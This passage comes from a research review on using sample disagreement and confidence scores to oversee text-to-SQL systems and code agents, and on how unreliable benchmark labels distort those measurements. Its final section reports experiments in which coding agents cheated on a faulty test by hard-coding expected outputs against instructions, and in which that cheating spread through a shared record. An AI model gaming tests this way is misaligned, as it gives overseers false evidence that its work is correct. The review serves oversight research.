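Depending on the model, 3 to 11 per cent of questions had an answer that matched the reference on the shipped database but not on the suite. Even though it could abstain, the system still answered 61 to 95 per cent of these questions across six confidence scores. False merges inflate confidence, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the six scores used only token probabilities and also greatly understated the error rate.

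The researchers also switched only the labels to the suite's, keeping the classes from the shipped database. All four models then had to abstain on every question to keep measured errors under 5 per cent. When the classes also came from the suite, three of the models could answer between 56 and 63 per cent of questions under the same limit. These stricter classes helped less at a limit of 10 per cent, where they added at most 9 percentage points to the share of questions answered.

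### Why the stricter check is not the truth

The suite compares each answer with the reference query on more databases, but it can't detect errors in the reference itself. Liu and colleagues therefore asked two SQL experts to judge 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models. The experts ran each query without seeing the reference query, the confidence score or the result of either check. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was right in 97.9 per cent of cases.

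The table shows the error rate of the system that uses the shipped database, again as a percentage of all questions, with a nominal limit of 10 per cent.

| Model | Shipped database | Suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8 | 20.3 | 17.2 |

For questions the experts left undecided, the last column uses the suite's label. Handling these questions differently, or using only one expert's judgements, gives error rates 6 to 12 points above the reported figure. The shipped database understated the errors for both models. The suite overstated them for Kwai-32B but understated them for XiYan-32B, so a stricter check does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

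The experts rejected only 36.8 per cent of XiYan-32B's answers that failed the suite and 36.3 per cent of Kwai-32B's, so most answers that failed were not wrong. They also rejected 17.7 and 15.1 per cent, respectively, of the answers that passed. Many more answers passed than failed, so about 72 of XiYan-32B's wrong answers passed the suite and only 21 failed it. On answers where the two experts agreed, results on the shipped database matched their verdict 79 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 and 74 per cent for the suite.

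Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer examine why 521 answers that passed on the shipped database failed on the suite. It attributed 26 per cent of these failures to real errors, 37 per cent to ambiguous questions, 21 per cent to suspected defects in the reference query and 16 per cent to unrealistic data in the suite.

Some reference queries are wrong. One searches for a student named "timmothy ward" in lower case, but the database stores "Timmothy Ward", so the query finds nobody. Another looks for the car with the best fuel economy but sorts the numbers alphabetically, because the column is stored as text, and returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. Comparison with these references rejects correct queries and accepts queries that repeat the mistakes.

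Two other experts checked the reference queries for 153 of the 508 questions. Weighting their findings to represent the whole set, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5 per cent of the questions have a defective reference query, with an interval from 12.2 to 22.8 per cent. The experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis, but they did not know which references the AI reviewer had flagged. Klopfenstein and colleagues had found many faulty references among their counterexamples on BIRD, so the problem is not limited to Spider.

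Auditing only the rejected answers can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues applied the AI reviewer's labels to every answer that failed the suite and counted the passing answers as correct, the error rate fell 3 to 5 points below the reported one, which made the guarantee look too cautious. The experts also examined the passing answers and found that many were wrong, which reversed the conclusion for both models they covered.

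### Testing a confidence score with its own check

The equivalence check also affects how good a confidence score appears to be. The table shows the AUROC of top-class mass for the two models the experts examined.

| Model | Classes formed with | Shipped-database labels | Suite labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | Shipped database | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.627 |
| Kwai-32B | Suite | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.697 |
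| XiYan-32B | Shipped database | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.560 |
| XiYan-32B | Suite | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.575 |

In every row, the AUROC is higher when the labels come from the check that formed the classes than when they come from the other check. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 16 combinations of four agreement scores and four models. The other three scores were semantic entropy, the sum of squared shares and the number of classes. If the suite's labels were simply harder to predict, every score would have done worse with them. The scores based on token probabilities, which use no equivalence check, showed no such reversal.

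The expert labels provide an independent test of whether a stricter equivalence check, forming classes with the suite instead of the shipped database, improves the ranking. They cover fewer questions than the other columns, so Liu and colleagues recalculated the comparison on the same questions. With the suite's labels, the stricter check improved the AUROC by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B. With expert labels, Kwai-32B still had a clear gain of 7.0 points, but the gain for XiYan-32B fell to 1.5 points. The XiYan-32B gain could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.2 to 4.3 points, which also excludes the 8.3 points found with the suite's labels.

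Conformal risk control is valid for any score, so these findings do not break its assumptions. They do weaken the evidence that a score will let a system answer many questions. Judged against the experts' labels, XiYan-32B's agreement scores were only slightly better than guessing. The study covers one benchmark and models derived from the Qwen family, and the experts judged one set of samples from each of two models, so these effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

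### Moving to new databases

A threshold set on one company's databases may not be valid for another's, because the questions are no longer exchangeable. Liu and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by setting the threshold on nine databases and measuring errors on the other ten. The average error rate, measured with the shipped databases, was between 8.9 and 11.0 per cent, close to the nominal 10. In this experiment, faulty labels were a bigger problem than the change of databases.

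Larger changes can do more harm. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another in other tasks, such as extracting names from text and answering questions. Of the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate was above the limit, 14 missed the target. Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived did not prevent these failures, though it helped when the data changed gradually.

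Labelling questions from the new setting can restore exchangeability, but the confidence score may still be too weak to be useful there. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested models on databases not seen in training. They used a labelled sample from those databases to fit a rule for abstaining, with token probabilities as the confidence score. For DAIL-SQL, the rule rejected 98 per cent of the wrong queries but also most of the correct ones, so the share of questions that received a correct query fell from 76.5 to 18.8 per cent.

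## Using disagreement to oversee code agents

A code agent works in a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. An overseer can compare several patches for the same request, but every part of the method is harder than it is for queries and short functions.

The legal inputs are rarely written down. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give the example of a field that holds a year. Its developers may assume that the year is always positive without documenting it, in which case a difference that appears only for negative years would not matter. Comparing return values is also not enough, because a patch can change side effects.

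Resampling takes a lot of agent time. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to 107 lines in four files on average. One run can last 15 minutes, so ten candidates may take two and a half hours in total.

Tests cover only part of what a patch can affect. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's other tests on patches that the benchmark had accepted from three agents, and 7.8 per cent of the patches failed.

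### Whether two patches are equivalent

Ugare and Chandra study whether two patches give the same result on every test in the repository, which is a narrower question than full equivalence. They had Claude Opus 4.5 predict the answer by reading the code without running it. They chose 170 hard pairs of patches, each pair from different agents that had worked on the same bug. In many pairs, the patches look alike but only one passes.

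One pair of patches changes how Django, the Python web framework, prints two-digit years. The first patch calls `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. The second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Both seem to turn 476 into 76, but the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes. Opus missed this when the prompt didn't structure its reasoning, but found it when required to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before drawing a conclusion.

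The structured prompt raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 per cent but needed 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs. The published percentages correspond to a drop from 22 to 7 false splits among 100 equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 of the more serious false merges among 70 different pairs.

Opus compared each of 200 randomly chosen patches, half of which passed the tests, with the reference patch, the developers' own fix. It correctly predicted the test result for 93 per cent of them, against 73 per cent for a simple measure of text similarity. In both experiments Opus could read the tests, and even a perfect score would mean only that its predictions matched the test results.

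Kachroo and colleagues built FEAgent to find differences that tests miss. It maps each program's calls, branches, data flow and side effects, and a language model uses this map to propose inputs that might separate the two programs. Two more instances of the model then predict what happens on each input. Each is given only one of the programs, because a model given both tends to treat them as equivalent and explain away the differences. An ordinary program compares the predictions and returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

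FEAgent flagged 109 of the 331 test-passing patches mentioned earlier as different from the reference. Running the code confirmed 94 of these differences, or 28.4 per cent of all the patches. Fourteen did not reproduce, and one check was inconclusive. Wang and colleagues had found a similar share, 29.6 per cent, using different agents and a tool that prompts a model to write tests on which two patches give different results. Both figures could be too low, since neither tool finds every difference.

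Model judges that do not run the code flag more functional differences than checks that do. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two small models flagged 62 and 66 per cent of test-passing patches as functionally different from the reference, with 57 per cent flagged by both. These patches were different from the ones checked by running the code, so false alarms may explain only part of the gap.

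Kachroo and colleagues also checked 1,200 pairs of Python programs from the EquiBench benchmark. Running the programs contradicted 216 of the labels, all of which had marked a pair as equivalent. In the category that pairs two people's solutions to the same contest problem, 111 of the 400 labels were wrong, assuming that the inputs were legal in those contests. A perfect judge could therefore have matched at most 72 per cent of the labels in that category, yet the best model scored 84.2 per cent. Some of the answers counted as correct must therefore have been wrong in the same way as the labels.

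### Different from the reference, or wrong

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed from the reference and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not tell whether the other 51 (66 per cent) were correct because the issue descriptions did not specify the intended behaviour.

In one undecided case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because it contained an object that Python cannot store. The agent's patch removed that object, so it is missing after the figure is loaded, whereas the reference patch keeps it available. The issue requires only that saving work, and both patches achieve this.

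A patch that breaks something outside the issue is easier to recognise. In one mode, the mathematics library SymPy was rejecting ordinary points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. An agent fixed this by switching off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Both the original code and the reference rejected those points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, use this pattern to help identify wrong patches. They run a short script on the original code, on the code with the reference fix and on the code with the agent's patch. If the first two outputs match and the third differs, the patch has changed behaviour that the reference fix preserved. They count a patch as wrong only if some script shows such a change and two language models also judge the patch incorrect.

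By this rule, 26.1 per cent of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. The rule misses incomplete fixes, because the original code and the reference differ on the reported bug itself. It may also be too strict in some cases. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches it had marked wrong, one agreed with it on 10 and the other on 12.

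Tests can also reject good patches. Zhang and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the 2,001 tasks they examined had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In one task, the test calls a private method not named in the issue, so an agent could pass only by guessing the developers' design. Both kinds of error affect measurements of how well a confidence score predicts success on such benchmarks.

### Uncertainty during the run

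An overseer can estimate an agent's uncertainty from within a single run instead of sampling whole runs. *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) resamples the agent's reasoning at every turn, where a turn consists of some reasoning and one action. By default, it draws 14 extra versions of each turn and merges steps that mean the same, which produces a graph of the directions the agent might have taken. Graphs with more branches and less certain steps score higher, and the run's uncertainty is the average score over all turns.

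Across nine open models and five benchmarks, GRUET's AUROC averaged 0.755, compared with 0.584 for semantic entropy computed at each turn and then averaged. Liang and colleagues did not test semantic entropy on finished patches grouped by behaviour. GRUET merges two actions if a model places their texts close together, without checking that the actions are equivalent, so it can treat code that differs by one crucial character as the same.

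Runs on SWE-bench took around forty turns, so GRUET needs roughly 560 extra samples per run. Liang and colleagues suggest a version that needs fewer samples because it resamples only the first turn, but it works poorly on repository tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the full version had an average AUROC between 0.68 and 0.76, depending on the model family. The first-turn version ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.63.

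Asking the agent how likely it is to have succeeded takes much less compute. Kaddour and colleagues gave each finished patch to a second agent, built on the same model, that could read the repository but not run the tests.

| Model | Actual success, % | Average predicted success, % | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
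| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Faulty tests cannot explain the whole gap between actual and predicted success. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit's estimate that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Even if the tests for each of those tasks had rejected a correct patch, actual success would be at most about 65, 52 and 57 per cent, still below the predictions.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and brought them closer to the truth. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so the reviewer became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. With only 100 tasks, the changes in AUROC could be due to chance for all three models.

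Agreement between models did not help either. For 87 per cent of the tasks, the three models agreed before any work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

### When a trusted program exists

Users sometimes ask an agent to change how a program works without changing what it does, as in a refactoring, a migration to another language or an optimisation. The existing program is then the specification, so a proof that the new version is equivalent shows that it is correct, within the limits of what the proof covers. An equivalent version also keeps any bugs in the existing program.

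In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol speed up functions and prove in the Lean proof assistant that each new version was equivalent to the original. One function finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The original version decides for each element whether to take it or skip it, which can mean exploring 2ⁿ possibilities for n elements. The agent's version fills in a table in about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. For the proof, the agent had to find a statement linking each table entry to the original recursion.

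The agent produced faster versions of 156 out of 189 functions, each with a proof. Lean checks each proof in a fresh copy of the repository, so the agent cannot pass by altering the original function or adding a convenient assumption. Tests offer less protection. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5 per cent of the GPU programs that one optimisation system accepted.

Few real applications are written in Lean, so the researchers first had agents translate existing ones from C, C++, Go and Rust. On 17 translated applications, the agent proved 92 rewrites correct, and 47 of 51 typical uses became faster. On average, the Lean versions were still about seven times slower than the original programs.

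The proofs cover only the step from the translated program to the faster one. Only tests support the translation itself. Across 40 applications, the translations passed 87.7 per cent of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The proofs also don't cover functions that read files or use the network, and users must trust Lean's compiler.

Three agents translated each program separately, using different strategies, and other agents looked for inputs on which the translations differed. Running the original program on such an input shows which translation is wrong, so every disagreement can become a test with a known answer. A single agent without this process scored 68.2 per cent on the hidden tests. The full process also included repeated repair and other sources of tests, so disagreement accounts for only part of the improvement over that score.

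### When only a request exists

A bug report or feature request doesn't come with a correct program. For a bug fix, the original code can still serve as a partial specification of the behaviour the report doesn't mention. For the behaviour that should change, a reviewer can use disagreement between candidates only to decide where to look.

Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and 200 of the patches are wrong. A person reviews every task on which the candidates disagree and catches every wrong patch among them. Suppose also that disagreement flags two thirds of the wrong patches and no correct ones. Two thirds is about the rate at which Valentin and colleagues detected tasks with errors. The person then reviews 133 patches, and 67 of the 867 accepted without review are wrong. The table compares this with less favourable cases and with reviewing 133 patches at random.

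| Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged | Patches to review | Wrong patches left | Error rate among unread patches, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | None | 133 | 67 of 867 | 7.7 |
| Two thirds | 20% | 293 | 67 of 707 | 9.5 |
| One third | None | 67 | 133 of 933 | 14.3 |
| One third | 20% | 227 | 133 of 773 | 17.2 |
| Random choice | Random choice | 133 | 173 of 867 | 20.0 |

The top row is probably too optimistic for patches. The two-thirds rate comes from short Python functions with one correct output per input, whereas correct patches can differ from one another, and those differences can cause false alarms.

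The reviewer therefore also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged patches. If 7.7 per cent of unflagged patches are wrong, a sample of 100 should contain about eight wrong ones. A much higher count would suggest that the rule is missing more errors than expected. If the reviewer's labels are correct, the same sample could also help set a threshold with a formal guarantee, as for text-to-SQL systems that abstain.

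### What to do with each verdict

A proof, a counterexample and a failure to reach a verdict call for different responses, which also depend on whether a trusted program exists.

| Result of the check | Trusted program exists | Only a request exists |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence | Accept the behaviour that the proof covers and test the rest | Put the candidates in one class and review one of them |
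| Counterexample | Run it, and reject the change if the input is legal | Run it, and show the user the input and both outputs |
| No verdict | Keep the old program or send the change to a reviewer | Search further, then send the candidates to a reviewer |

A proof that two candidates are equivalent saves a reviewer from reading both. A counterexample is often more useful, because it turns a vague request into a specific question. In the Matplotlib case, the question would be whether a figure should still have the removed object after loading. The user's answer becomes a test that rules out every candidate in the class that doesn't match that answer.

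A missing verdict should not count as agreement, since that would let the least-examined patches through. Rejecting an optimisation does little harm, because the old program still works and is only slower. But rejecting a bug fix leaves the bug in place, so someone has to decide whether to accept the patch without a verdict.

### Agents that see one another's work

Agents that work separately can still fail on the same tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by different combinations of agent, model and programming language. In a million tests, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Combining programs still reduced failures,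 from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

The separation between agents disappears if they can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study cheating on automated checks. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade working around it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent could, for example, write code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

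Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Suppose ten agents each decide independently whether to cheat. At the 7 per cent rate, at least one cheats about half the time, but the chance that all ten do is negligible, so a cheater's output on the faulty test will differ from the honest agents' outputs. At the 94 per cent rate, all ten cheat 54 per cent of the time. Their outputs on the faulty test then match, and an equivalence check that uses this test will show perfect agreement.

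Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was marked as accepted.

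Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore do not show how often cheating would start or spread among agents in ordinary use.

There is reason to keep candidates apart until the comparison is finished, with no shared record, chat or memory. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Separation does not remove a tendency that all copies of a model share, and agreement is generally weaker evidence against deliberate misbehaviour than against honest error.
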